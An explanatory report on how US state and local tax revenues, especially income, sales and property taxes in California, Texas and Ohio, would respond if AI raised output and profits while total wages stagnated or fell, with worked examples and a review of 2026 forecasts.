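# How state and local government finances would respond if AI raised output and profits while wages fell

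## What states and cities live on, and what decoupling would change

State and local governments in the United States run most everyday public services, including schools, police, roads, courts, public universities and a large part of Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. They pay for these mainly with taxes on what people earn, buy and own. State and local taxes averaged $7,316 a resident nationally in fiscal 2024, according to Makings (2026), *Washington’s state and local taxes and spending per capita ranked 13th highest*.

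Much of state and local revenue depends on wages. Workers pay income tax on their wages, and they use those wages to pay sales tax on purchases and property tax on their homes. Decoupling means that output and profits rise while total wages stagnate or fall. This could occur if artificial intelligence took over the work of many highly paid employees while the companies that had employed them kept growing. It may never happen, but if it did, the effect on a government's budget would depend on what that government taxes, which varies widely among American states and cities.

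### Where the money comes from

The revenue from a tax equals its rate multiplied by its tax base, the total amount the rate applies to, such as all the taxable wages in a state or the assessed value of all the property in a city. The money a government raises itself, through taxes and charges such as tuition and hospital fees, is its own-source revenue. The rest of its revenue is grants from higher levels of government.

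Taxes supplied 46.9 percent of state general revenue in fiscal 2024 and federal funds supplied 34.2 percent, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Where States Get Their Money*. The federal share had fallen 1.8 percentage points in a year as pandemic aid ran down, but federal funds were still the largest single source of revenue in 13 states. The two largest state taxes are personal income taxes, which made up 33.7 percent of state tax collections in fiscal 2025, and general sales taxes, which made up 30.9 percent, according to Pew's *How States Raise Their Tax Dollars*.

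Unlike states, local governments get most of their general revenue from state aid (30 percent) and property tax (28 percent). Personal income taxes bring in about 2 percent and corporate income taxes about half of one percent. Localities in New York State collect three quarters of all local corporate income tax in the country. Nearly everywhere else, cities have no direct way to tax a rise in profits.

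The two tables below compare three states using the newest full set of Census figures, the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 State & Local Government Finance Datasets and Tables* (2026). The local shares come from the Lincoln Institute's *Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*. The state shares come from subtracting those local amounts from the totals in the institute's *State and Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*. Some columns don't add to exactly 100 because of rounding.

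| State government taxes, fiscal 2024 (% of state tax collections) | All states | California | Texas | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 33 | 46 | 0 | 27 |
| General sales | 32 | 20 | 62 | 44 |
| Selective sales (fuel, alcohol, tobacco and the like) | 14 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Corporate income | 11 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Property | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other taxes | 9 | 9 | 14 | 6 |

| Local government revenue, fiscal 2024 (% of local general revenue) | All localities | California | Texas | Ohio |
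|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax | 28 | 22 | 36 | 26 |
| General and selective sales taxes | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Personal income or wage tax | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Corporate income tax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Charges and fees | 17 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Aid from the state | 30 | 37 | 25 | 26 |
| Aid from Washington | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other taxes and revenue | 9 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

California's state government gets 62 percent of its tax revenue from personal and corporate income taxes. The state's cities, counties and school districts levy neither tax, but they are still exposed to a fall in wages because 37 percent of their revenue comes from the state. Some of that is federal money that the state passes on, but a good part comes from state income taxes.

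Texas has no personal income tax. Census data also show no corporate income tax revenue, though the state levies a franchise tax on businesses that the Census Bureau counts in another category. The state relies mainly on sales taxes, and local governments rely on property tax, which supplies four fifths of their tax revenue. Wages therefore affect tax revenue in Texas only through how people spend them.

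Ohio's cities tax wages directly and apply the same kind of tax to the net profits of businesses. Columbus, for example, takes 2.5 percent of what people earn there. Statewide, localities raised $7.7 billion from individuals through these taxes in fiscal 2024 and $0.6 billion from corporations. The $7.7 billion was 23 percent of local tax revenue, but that share understates how exposed cities are to falling wages, because the total includes school districts, which rely mostly on property tax. An older tally, Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Local Governments Raise Their Tax Dollars*, puts Ohio's share at 41 percent, probably because it covers only cities and counties. The National League of Cities (2023) estimates that only about one city in ten relies mostly on income or wage taxes.

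### Why a loss soon forces a choice

When federal revenue falls, Congress can maintain spending and borrow the difference, for decades if lenders allow it, in a currency that the country's own central bank issues. States and cities can't do this. Nearly every state's constitution or statutes require a balanced operating budget (Vermont is usually cited as the exception), and cities face similar rules under state law or their own charters.

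Balanced-budget rules vary in strength. Some require only that the governor propose a balanced budget, some that the legislature pass one, and the strictest forbid the state to carry a deficit into the following year. They generally apply to running costs such as salaries and school aid, and leave governments free to borrow for bridges and buildings. Governments often get around the rules by delaying a payment until the next fiscal year, skipping a pension contribution or selling an office building. These measures postpone the gap for a year or two and usually make it bigger.

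The general fund, the account that matters most here, holds a state's own taxes and fees and pays for most of its broad services. The *Fiscal Survey of States* (2026), from the National Association of State Budget Officers (NASBO), reports that 30 states write a budget every year and 19 mainly every two years, and that the fiscal year ends in June in 46 states. If income tax receipts drop in the autumn, a state therefore usually has months rather than years to respond.

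A state or city facing a budget shortfall can cut spending, raise taxes, draw on reserves or hope for federal help. Reserves can cover a temporary shortfall but can't close a structural deficit, a gap between spending and revenue that persists without a recession. Decoupling could produce such a deficit. Tax increases face legal as well as political limits. The Texas constitution bans a personal income tax, California's legislature needs a two-thirds vote to raise state taxes, and an Ohio city must ask its voters before it sets an income tax rate above 1 percent. Many states also cap property taxes, and local governments may levy only the taxes that state law allows.

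*Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, by Feler and Senses, compares 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, when imports from China displaced a great deal of American manufacturing. Where incomes fell relative to other places, house prices and business activity fell too, followed by property and sales tax receipts and then spending. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, public welfare spending per resident fell by 7.7 percent and education spending by 0.9 percent. State and federal grants replaced only part of the lost revenue, partly because the grant formulas did not respond to a locality's own revenue losses, and partly because states whose other regions were also struggling had less to distribute. The study is good evidence that localities cut services when they lose revenue, but because production in those places shrank along with wages, it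 is weaker evidence about an economy in which output keeps rising.

### The starting position

City finances were sound but tightening, according to the latest edition of the National League of Cities' annual survey, *City Fiscal Conditions 2025* (Omeyr and Tanksali, 2025). The League says the survey drew on 263 cities and a close reading of 213 city budgets (National League of Cities, 2025). In August 2026, the League's *Property Tax Collections and Local Fiscal Health* (2026) still cited that edition's finding that nearly half of cities had held property tax collections steady.

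In the survey, 52 percent of finance officers said their city could meet its needs better in fiscal 2025 than the year before, down from 64 percent a year earlier. Only 45 percent expected an improvement in fiscal 2026. General fund revenue grew by 3.9 percent after inflation in fiscal 2024, but spending grew faster, by 7.5 percent. For 2025, cities budgeted for a 1.9 percent fall in inflation-adjusted revenue as federal aid expired and the post-pandemic rebound faded. More than half of general fund money goes to police and fire services, which are hard to cut quickly.

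Averages like these obscure the finances of the largest cities, where many of the best-paid office jobs are. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) found that at least 20 of the 25 most populous cities reported budget gaps for fiscal 2026. Lawrence and Langofer (2026), in *Chicago and New York City show most fiscal stress in the nation*, judged Chicago and New York to be under extreme pressure on nearly every measure they used, but found that 42 of the 100 largest cities showed at most one warning sign. Lerner (2026), in *Local goverment sector faces challenges, some still bullish*, cited strategists at the bond investor Breckinridge who said that rating agencies took negative action on both New York and Chicago in the first half of 2026.

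States are in a similar position. Their fiscal 2027 budgets hold general fund spending nearly flat, and NASBO reports that targeted cuts and the elimination of vacant posts remain more common than earlier in the decade. But collections exceeded the original forecasts in most states in fiscal 2026, and budget officers expect sales, personal income and corporate income taxes all to grow in 2027. Decoupling does not appear in these figures, but it would be slow to appear because personal income tax also applies to investment gains, so a strong stock market can hide weak wages for a while.

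### Decoupling and the labor share

The labor share is the part of all income produced that goes to workers as pay and benefits. If an economy produces $100 of income and workers receive $60, the labor share is 60 percent. The remaining $40 goes to the owners of businesses, buildings, land and loans. From one year to the next the share moves by simple arithmetic:

new labor share = old labor share × (1 + growth of total pay) ÷ (1 + growth of total income)

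Suppose total income starts at $100 and labor's share is a round 60 percent, or $60. If total income grows by 3 percent a year for five years, to about $116, while total pay stays at $60, the labor share falls to roughly 52 percent. This is the mild form of decoupling, in which wages stagnate. In the severe form, pay falls below $60 and the labor share drops further.

A falling labor share does not by itself reduce revenue from a tax on wages. If pay grows by 1 percent a year in the same example, the labor share still falls to about 54 percent, but total pay rises to $63 and the tax brings in more than before. Revenue forecasters therefore need the dollar total of wages more than the labor share. They also need to know whose wages fell, because most state income taxes have graduated rates, under which a dollar lost from a large salary reduces revenue more than a dollar lost from a small one.

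### One dollar, from salary to profit

Take one dollar that an employer used to pay an analyst and now keeps as profit, because software does the work.

The dollar drops out of the state's personal income tax base at once, since employers withhold that tax from each paycheck. In a place like Columbus, it drops out of the city's wage tax base the same day. It may also drop out of the base for the state's unemployment insurance tax, which employers owe on each worker's pay up to a cap, though that money goes into a separate trust fund. General and selective sales tax revenue falls next, as the analyst buys less. Revenue from public charges such as tuition, tolls and transit fares may then fall too.

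Property tax revenue responds most slowly. If enough analysts lose their salaries, demand for housing weakens and prices fall, but assessors lower their valuations only afterward. Omeyr and Tanksali note that property tax receipts tend to reflect values from one to three years earlier, whereas sales and income taxes move with the economy. Commercial property tax revenue declines through the same slow process when employers need less office space.

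How the dollar is taxed next depends on what the company does with it. If it becomes profit, it may be subject to a state corporate income tax, but not necessarily in the state where the analyst worked, because a formula called apportionment divides a company's profit among the states where it does business. A few cities also tax business profits. If the business is a partnership or a similar firm that pays no corporate tax itself, the profit is taxed as the owners' personal income.

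If the company pays the dollar out as a dividend, the shareholder's home state can tax it as personal income, provided the shareholder is a person and the state has such a tax. Pension funds and university endowments generally owe nothing. If the company keeps the dollar or buys back its own shares, shareholders gain through a higher share price, and states tax that gain only when they sell. A shareholder who holds the shares until death may never pay income tax on the gain. When shareholders spend money, they pay sales tax where they shop.

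The company might instead spend the dollar on servers or a new building. The place where they stand can collect sales tax on the purchase and property tax later, unless the state has exempted them. If the dollar goes to the firm that supplies the AI, it becomes that firm's revenue rather than the employer's profit, and the supplier can use it in the same ways, quite possibly in another state.

So governments where the worker works and lives lose revenue quickly, while the gains are conditional and can go to governments anywhere. Not every government would necessarily lose. California could recover part of the income tax it loses on salaries, because it taxes dividends and investment gains at the same rates as wages and many owners of technology shares live there. Texas has no personal income tax, so it would lose none on the salary and gain none on the dividend; its budgets depend on whether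 spending and property values hold up. Ohio's state government taxes companies' gross receipts instead of corporate income, and those receipts are the same whether a dollar of them goes to an analyst or to the owners. Columbus would lose its 2.5 cents of tax on the analyst's dollar in the first pay period and could recover it only if the profit counted as earned in Columbus.

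## Choosing a scenario: how far wages fall and where the money goes

Following one dollar from salary to profit shows which taxes would raise less and which might raise more. A budget forecast also depends on how many such dollars leave the payroll, how many return when the analyst finds other work, and who receives the rest. Forecasters can't observe these in advance, so they have to make assumptions, which largely determine the result.

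Price and Suresh (2026), of the nonprofit research institute RAND, offer a good way to organize the choices in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. They define four scenarios by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the companies selling AI charge monopoly prices or roughly what the AI costs them to run. They apply this framework to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labor, and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

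They conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. Taxes on the extra profits would not make up for the lost taxes on labor unless Congress raised corporate rates a great deal. Those rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labor. Even if displaced workers found jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession.

The full-displacement case is an outer limit, too extreme for a city to budget around. The 10 percent case is closer to something a budget office could use, but it has to be adapted from federal to state and local revenue. Price and Suresh count 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 as coming from individual income and payroll taxes. That share overstates the dependence on wages, because individual income tax also falls on dividends and investment gains. In a later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*,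 Wenger (2026) estimates that taxes on labor provide about two thirds of federal revenue. States and localities depend less directly on wages, and much of their exposure comes through workers' spending, workers' home values and how much aid higher levels of government can afford.

### How many jobs go, and at what pay

Researchers disagree about whose jobs are most at risk. Wenger cites an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. By contrast, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and that more than 70 percent of the declining employment could be in the bottom two fifths of the wage distribution, mainly in office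 support, retail and transport. About 60 percent of the growing employment could be in the top two fifths.

The effect on total wages follows from a short formula:

fall in total wages = share of workers displaced × their pay relative to the average × (1 − share rehired × new pay as a fraction of old pay)

The table applies it to an illustrative case in which AI displaces 10 percent of workers and everyone else's pay stays the same.

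| Pay of displaced workers | Nobody rehired | Half rehired at 70% of old pay | All rehired at 70% of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the average | −6.0% | −3.9% | −1.8% |
| Average | −10.0% | −6.5% | −3.0% |
| Twice the average | −20.0% | −13.0% | −6.0% |

The same 10 percent displacement can therefore cut total wages by less than 2 percent or by 20 percent. Graduated income tax rates would widen the range of revenue losses further. The number of jobs lost is not enough to estimate how much revenue would fall.

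Everyone else's pay would change too. Displaced professionals might move into other occupations and push wages down there, or a richer economy might bid those wages up. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the second effect can be larger. Their study, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, was written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of "cognitive" work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and the workers it displaces look for jobs elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent higher.

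In that scenario, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 45 percent, but output is 32 percent higher than without AI. Since 45 percent of 1.32 is about 0.60, total labor income is about the same as it would have been without AI, as Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. So if wages would have grown without AI, even this extreme scenario is not decoupling as defined here.

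A state could still lose income tax when total pay holds up, because some of the pay would move from lawyers in high brackets to electricians in lower ones. A city that depends on office work could lose much more, but the model has no regions, so it can't show that loss. The model also makes re-employment look easier than it usually is, because it assumes that a software developer who becomes an electrician immediately earns the full electrician's wage, with no reduction for lost experience. And it leaves out the further jobs lost when displaced workers spend less. Including any of these would make the wage forecast worse for at least some governments.

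Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look further ahead, over 30 years. Their scenarios start from faster growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. The table compares these scenarios with the others. None of these economists assigns probabilities to the scenarios.

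| Study and scenario | Output | Work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% higher by 2030 | Unemployment up 0.1 point | Capital's share rises slightly |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% higher by 2030 | Cognitive employment down 4% | Labor share falls somewhat |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32% higher by 2030 | Nearly 1 in 5 cognitive workers unemployed | Labor share falls to 45% |
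| Dynan and colleagues, 1 | Productivity growth up 0.5 point a year | No jobs lost | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Dynan and colleagues, 2 | Same | No jobs lost | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| Dynan and colleagues, 3 | Same | 2% fewer workers | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| Dynan and colleagues, 4 | Productivity growth up 1 point a year | 6% fewer workers | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

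The speed of the fall in wages matters as much as its size. If total wages would otherwise grow by 4 percent a year, spreading the 13 percent fall from the earlier table over 15 years would slow their growth to about 3 percent a year, which a budget office could easily mistake for an ordinary slowdown. If the same fall took three years, total wages would shrink by a little under 1 percent a year. Slow change also harms individuals less because, as Dynan and colleagues point out, some workers retire and new ones train for other fields, so fewer people lose a job they already have.

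### Profits, lower prices or owners elsewhere

Suppose a consulting firm sells $100 of services, pays $60 in wages and $30 to suppliers, and keeps $10 as profit. AI that costs $4 to run can now do work that cost the firm $40 in wages. The example below assumes that the state taxes wages and profits at 5 percent.

| | Before AI | AI at a monopoly price | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $100 | $100 | $64 |
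| Wages | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| Other suppliers | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Cost of running the AI | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Consulting firm's profit | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| AI company's profit | $0 | $36 | $0 |
| State tax on wages and profits | $3.50 | $3.30 | $1.50 |

If a single company controls the AI, it can charge nearly as much as the salaries it replaces. The consulting firm is no better off, its customers pay the same prices as before, and $36 that used to be wages becomes the AI company's profit. A state that can tax all of that profit loses very little revenue.

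If many companies sell equally good AI, its price falls to about $4. The consulting firm's rivals buy it too and cut their own prices to win customers, until everyone charges $64. Customers get the same service, but $36 of taxable income has disappeared. A sales tax on the service would also bring in less. Cheap AI can therefore hurt tax revenue more than profitable AI. Price and Suresh go further and say that firms that AI undercuts or replaces could lose the profit they had before, and that broad price declines could shrink the economy measured in dollars even if real output held steady.

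*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a model of how productive AI would have to become before taxes on its profits could pay every citizen a regular income. The required productivity is much higher when competition is strong than when a few companies dominate the market, because competition leaves less profit to tax.

But the loss in the right-hand column is not certain. Customers have saved $36, and if they spend it on restaurant meals or home repairs, it becomes somebody else's wages and profits, perhaps in the same state. Tax bases would shrink overall only if prices fell broadly and spending in dollars did not recover. The Federal Reserve, which aims for 2 percent inflation, would try to prevent that, though it might not succeed quickly. Cheap AI would also lower some of the government's own bills, but not payments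 on existing bonds or promised pensions, which are fixed in dollars or rise by formula.

Who owns the AI company can matter as much as what it charges. If its $36 profit belongs to another state for tax purposes, the government where the consultants worked collects $1.50 in the monopoly case too. That government loses as much income tax as it would with cheap AI, but its residents don't get the lower prices.

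In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a study for the Yale Budget Lab, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3 percent. The gain would be larger if income did not shift from labor toward capital, which the federal government taxes more lightly. Axios noted in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that the top federal rate is 37 percent on labor income, 23.8 percent on long-term investment gains and 21 percent on corporate profit, and that retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter much of the capital. For most states, the harder question is whether they can tax the new income at all, which a national forecast does not show.

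### What the figures show so far

The labor share has fallen slowly for decades. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, puts it at 57 percent in 2023, the bottom of the 57 to 64 percent range it has mostly stayed within since the 1950s. Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent today. The two figures probably measure slightly different things, since economists differ in how they divide self-employed people's earnings between work and ownership. A forecaster should use one series throughout, because switching could create a false three-point fall or hide a real one.

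Profits are much smaller than wages. *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, a blog essay, gives 2025 totals of roughly $13 trillion in wages and salaries and $4.1 trillion in corporate profits, with profits growing faster. If 5 percent of those wages became profit, wages would fall by $650 billion and profits would rise by about 16 percent. A large shift of income from wages to profits should therefore be easier to see in profits than in wages, although profits also swing for many other reasons.

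The strongest sign of trouble is in white-collar employment. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, a shortfall of 4 to 5 percent. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

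Most of the missing workers were never hired in the first place. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. A state treasury can easily miss this kind of loss, because income tax revenue grows less than expected without a wave of layoffs or a jump in unemployment claims. The first losses should also be small, because beginners earn less than experienced staff. The losses would grow if those beginners never reached the senior salaries that yield the most tax.

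The 1.5 million figure depends on a trend line, and AI is only one of several possible reasons for the gap. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring wave. The timing makes those explanations hard to dismiss, because Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, insurance, information and professional services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. Those industries produce over 40 percent of national output and have kept growing as they shed staff, which is partly what decoupling would look like. But decoupling would also require their total pay to fall, and job counts don't measure that, since a firm can employ fewer people and pay them more.

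Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve are more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), they judge the effects on the labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and the recent pickup in productivity probably had earlier causes. They did most of their analysis by June 2026, and AI has kept improving since. As Korinek and colleagues observe, muted effects are consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the beginning of an extreme one. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

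### Will labor's share hold?

The think tank ITIF argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) that displaced workers will move into other occupations, some of which AI will create, as workers did after the spread of industrial machinery, computers and the internet. It also argues that labor's share would have to fall by an implausibly large amount to shrink tax revenue.

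ITIF's calculation starts with a labor share of 57 percent, a 17 percent tax rate on labor income and national tax revenue of about $4.7 trillion. With normal growth and a steady labor share, revenue rises to $4.9 trillion the next year. Revenue would fall below $4.7 trillion only if the labor share dropped to roughly 52 percent in that one year. The average decline over the past 73 years was 0.1 percent a year. For revenue to stay below its starting level, the share would have to keep falling, to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF concludes that governments should help workers retrain but not change the tax base, because heavier taxes on capital would discourage investment and research.

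The arithmetic is sound, and in one respect it understates ITIF's case, because the model subtracts the tax lost on wages but doesn't add the tax due on the profits that replace them. But the test for harm is very lenient, since revenue passes if it matches its starting level in dollars. Growth of about 4 percent a year must include inflation, so the same dollars would cover less of a state's salaries and hospital bills each year.

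In ITIF's model, each one-point drop in the labor share reduces revenue by about 1 percent. If the share fell from 57 to 52 percent over ten years, revenue would still rise by more than 40 percent in dollars, and ITIF would count no erosion. Yet the government would collect about 5 percent less than if the share had held steady. If the cost of its services had grown with the economy, it would have to close that gap with spending cuts or tax increases.

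The Windfall Trust, which studies how societies might share the gains from AI, disputes the assumption that growth will replace the lost revenue. Its paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, argues that most rich countries tax profits less than wages, that profits of foreign companies may escape tax altogether, and that gains reaching consumers as lower prices or free services produce no taxable income. Support for displaced workers also costs more. In six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. After subtracting the cost of support, revenue is 28 percent lower in the worst case.

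Those percentages don't transfer directly to American states, which rely on different taxes and leave much of the support for displaced workers to the federal government. Ieong and colleagues don't present them as predictions, either. But a typical American state, like an average OECD country, is not home to the leading AI companies, so the argument about foreign profits is more relevant to Ohio than to the United States as a whole.

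Federal debt forecasts are less reassuring for states than they might seem. All four of Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's scenarios reduce the national debt after 30 years, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP, according to Harvard GSAS's *How AI Might Impact Economy and What Government Could Do About It*. In the mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security benefits for people already retired rise with prices. Only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. States don't run a program like Social Security, and they can't wait 30 years for savings.

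ITIF's argument is stronger for the national total over the next few years. A nationwide fall in wages while output rises would break with decades of experience, and even the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues doesn't produce one. The case for erosion is stronger for particular places, especially those with many well-paid office workers and few owners of AI companies. It also gets stronger further into the future, when AI can do more of the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to. A sensible forecast would use slower wage growth as the main case and an outright fall in wages as a stress test for the budget.

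### Assumptions to declare

Two forecasters who both assume "10 percent displacement" can reach very different answers. To make a forecast possible to check, its author should state:

- how many jobs AI removes, including those that employers never fill, and what they paid
- how many years this takes
- how many displaced workers find other jobs, how long they search and what fraction of their old pay they earn
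- what happens to the pay of everyone else
- how the savings divide between profits and lower prices, and how much of the profit the government in question can tax
- how fast real output and prices each grow
- whether "loss" means less than last year's revenue, less than revenue would have been without AI, or less than current services will cost

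## Forecasting income taxes on wages, stock pay and investment gains

After stating the assumptions, a forecaster can start with the income tax, which responds to lost wages sooner than other major state taxes. The forecaster needs to estimate how much tax revenue the state loses as wages fall and how much it collects on the stock pay, dividends and investment gains that a successful AI industry produces.

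States differ in which of these kinds of income they tax. ThinkAdvisor's *10 states with highest top income tax rates 2026* (2026) counts 41 states that tax wages and salaries, 26 at graduated rates and 15 at a flat rate. Eight states, including Texas and Florida, have no individual income tax. Washington, as of February 2026, taxed only capital gains, the profit from selling shares or other assets for more than their purchase price. Missouri taxes wages but exempts capital gains. If AI raised share prices and lowered wages, income tax revenue would rise in Washington and fall in Missouri.

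### Why a few jobs carry so much of the tax

In a hypothetical state with 100 workers, 95 earn $60,000 and five earn $250,000. Under the Franchise Tax Board's *2025 California Tax Rate Schedules*, a single person with $60,000 of taxable income owes $2,184 and one with $250,000 owes $19,689. The better-paid worker earns about four times as much but pays nine times as much tax. The table shows what happens if AI removes one job.

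| Job removed | Share of jobs | Share of total pay | Revenue lost at a flat rate | Revenue lost at California's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at $60,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| One at $250,000 | 1% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Losing a high-paid job reduces revenue more than losing a low-paid one under any income tax, because more pay is lost, and graduated rates magnify the difference. If this state lost all five of its well-paid jobs, it would lose 5 percent of its jobs, 18 percent of its pay and 32 percent of its income tax revenue.

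In the $250,000 case, revenue falls about 1.8 times as fast as pay. Economists call this ratio the revenue elasticity, the percentage change in tax revenue when the tax base changes by 1 percent. It depends on which workers lose pay. If about four of the $60,000 jobs were lost instead, total pay would fall by about the same amount, but revenue would fall by only 3 percent and the elasticity would be 0.8. A budget office that takes its elasticity from past recessions therefore assumes that AI will displace the same mix of workers as those recessions did.

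### One $250,000 job in three states

The next table covers a single analyst who loses a $250,000 job and either finds no work or takes a job at $120,000. It counts the whole salary as taxable, although deductions and credits would reduce the California figures by several hundred dollars. The Pennsylvania figures use that state's flat rate of 3.07 percent, from PlainTaxData's *State rankings*.

| State income tax per year | California | Pennsylvania | Texas |
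|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on $250,000 | $19,689 | $7,675 | $0 |
| Tax on $120,000 | $7,599 | $3,684 | $0 |
| Loss if the analyst finds no job | $19,689 | $7,675 | $0 |
| Loss if the analyst finds a $120,000 job | $12,090 | $3,991 | $0 |

The new job cuts the analyst's pay by 52 percent, which reduces the tax by 52 percent in Pennsylvania and 61 percent in California. California's rates rise steeply up to about $73,000 and then stay at 9.3 percent until $371,000, so the state loses 9.3 cents in tax for each dollar of the pay cut. According to ustax.tools, the yearly inflation adjustment raised the 2026 thresholds by about 3.4 percent and left the rates unchanged. This lowers the tax on $250,000 by about $120.

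Time spent looking for work adds to the loss. If the analyst lost the old job on January 1 and started the new one in July, taxable income that year would be $60,000, and California would lose about $17,500. A forecast that assumed immediate re-employment would understate that loss by more than $5,000.

### How the income can come back

Part of what technology companies pay their staff already depends on share prices. Many grant restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or pass to the employee, in monthly or quarterly installments. California treats the shares as ordinary pay, valued at the market price on the day they vest. Employers usually sell some of them to pay the tax, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the nonpartisan budget adviser to California's legislature. An employee who receives 1,000 shares a year has $100,000 of taxable pay from them when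 the price is $100 and $200,000 when it is $200. If the employee's other income already reaches the 9.3 percent bracket, the state collects at least $9,300 more at the higher price.

Other stock income is taxed later. Wood LLP's *Can California Tax Options* explains that holders of incentive stock options, which let employees buy shares at a set price, generally owe regular income tax only when they sell the shares. Ordinary investors also owe no tax on their gains until they sell. California's top rate, which applies to both gains and wages, is 13.3 percent on taxable income above $1 million, according to ustax.tools' *California Tax Brackets 2026*.

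That high rate could make up for some of the lost salary tax. Suppose the analyst's employer pays the saved $250,000 to its shareholders as dividends. If they were all Californians in the top bracket, tax on the first $148,000 would replace the $19,689 the state lost. But a large company's shareholders live all over the world. If Californians owned a tenth of the shares, the state would collect about $3,300, a sixth of what it lost.

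Capital gains can bring in much more revenue, and much sooner, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in future years. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of annual profit, an extra $250,000 a year in profit adds $5 million to the company's value. Californians who own a tenth of the shares gain $500,000. If they sell and the top tax rate applies to the whole gain, the state collects $66,500, more than three times the annual tax it lost on the salary.

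But the state can tax that gain only once, while the salary would have produced tax every year. Steady profits support a steady share price, which creates no new gains. Tax on gains can keep replacing the lost wage tax only if share prices keep rising and owners keep selling. Dividends are a better long-term replacement but are much smaller at the start.

A shift from wages to investment gains would also move tax revenue between states. A state can tax wages earned within its borders, even by people who live elsewhere, but dividends and gains on shares are generally taxable only where the owner lives. If AI displaces an analyst in Philadelphia and the resulting gain goes to a shareholder in Palo Alto, Pennsylvania loses the tax on the salary and California collects the tax on the gain. If the shareholder lives in Florida, no state taxes the gain. California can also tax the portion of stock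 pay that an employee earned while working there, even if the employee has since moved away.

*California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives three reasons why the stock market listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic might bring California less tax revenue than expected. Some employees have stock units that vest with time alone, so these employees owe tax before a listing rather than all at once when it happens. Some employees have already sold shares in tender offers arranged by their companies. And some large shareholders borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which gives them cash without a taxable gain. The first two reasons mostly affect when the state collects the tax, but borrowing may mean the state never collects it.

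### California's boom without much hiring

California is the best available test of whether asset income can make up for weak wages. It has many of the companies investors expect to profit from AI, taxes their employees' stock pay and shareholders' gains at high rates, and has added few jobs.

Income tax collections grew at double their historical norm over the last three fiscal years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's November report, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index rose more than 150 percent from its low in late 2022. The office's May report, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), put the three-year rise in personal income tax at nearly 50 percent.

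By contrast, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reported that payroll employment was essentially flat from January to September 2026, and that early revisions suggested the state had been adding only about 2,000 jobs a month. Beacon Economics' *Beacon Employment Report* (2026) for October found that the information sector, which includes software and film, had lost 24,200 jobs in a year, or 4.6 percent, while health care had gained 105,300. A month later, Beacon reported a much better gain of 47,100 jobs, led by lower-paying industries.

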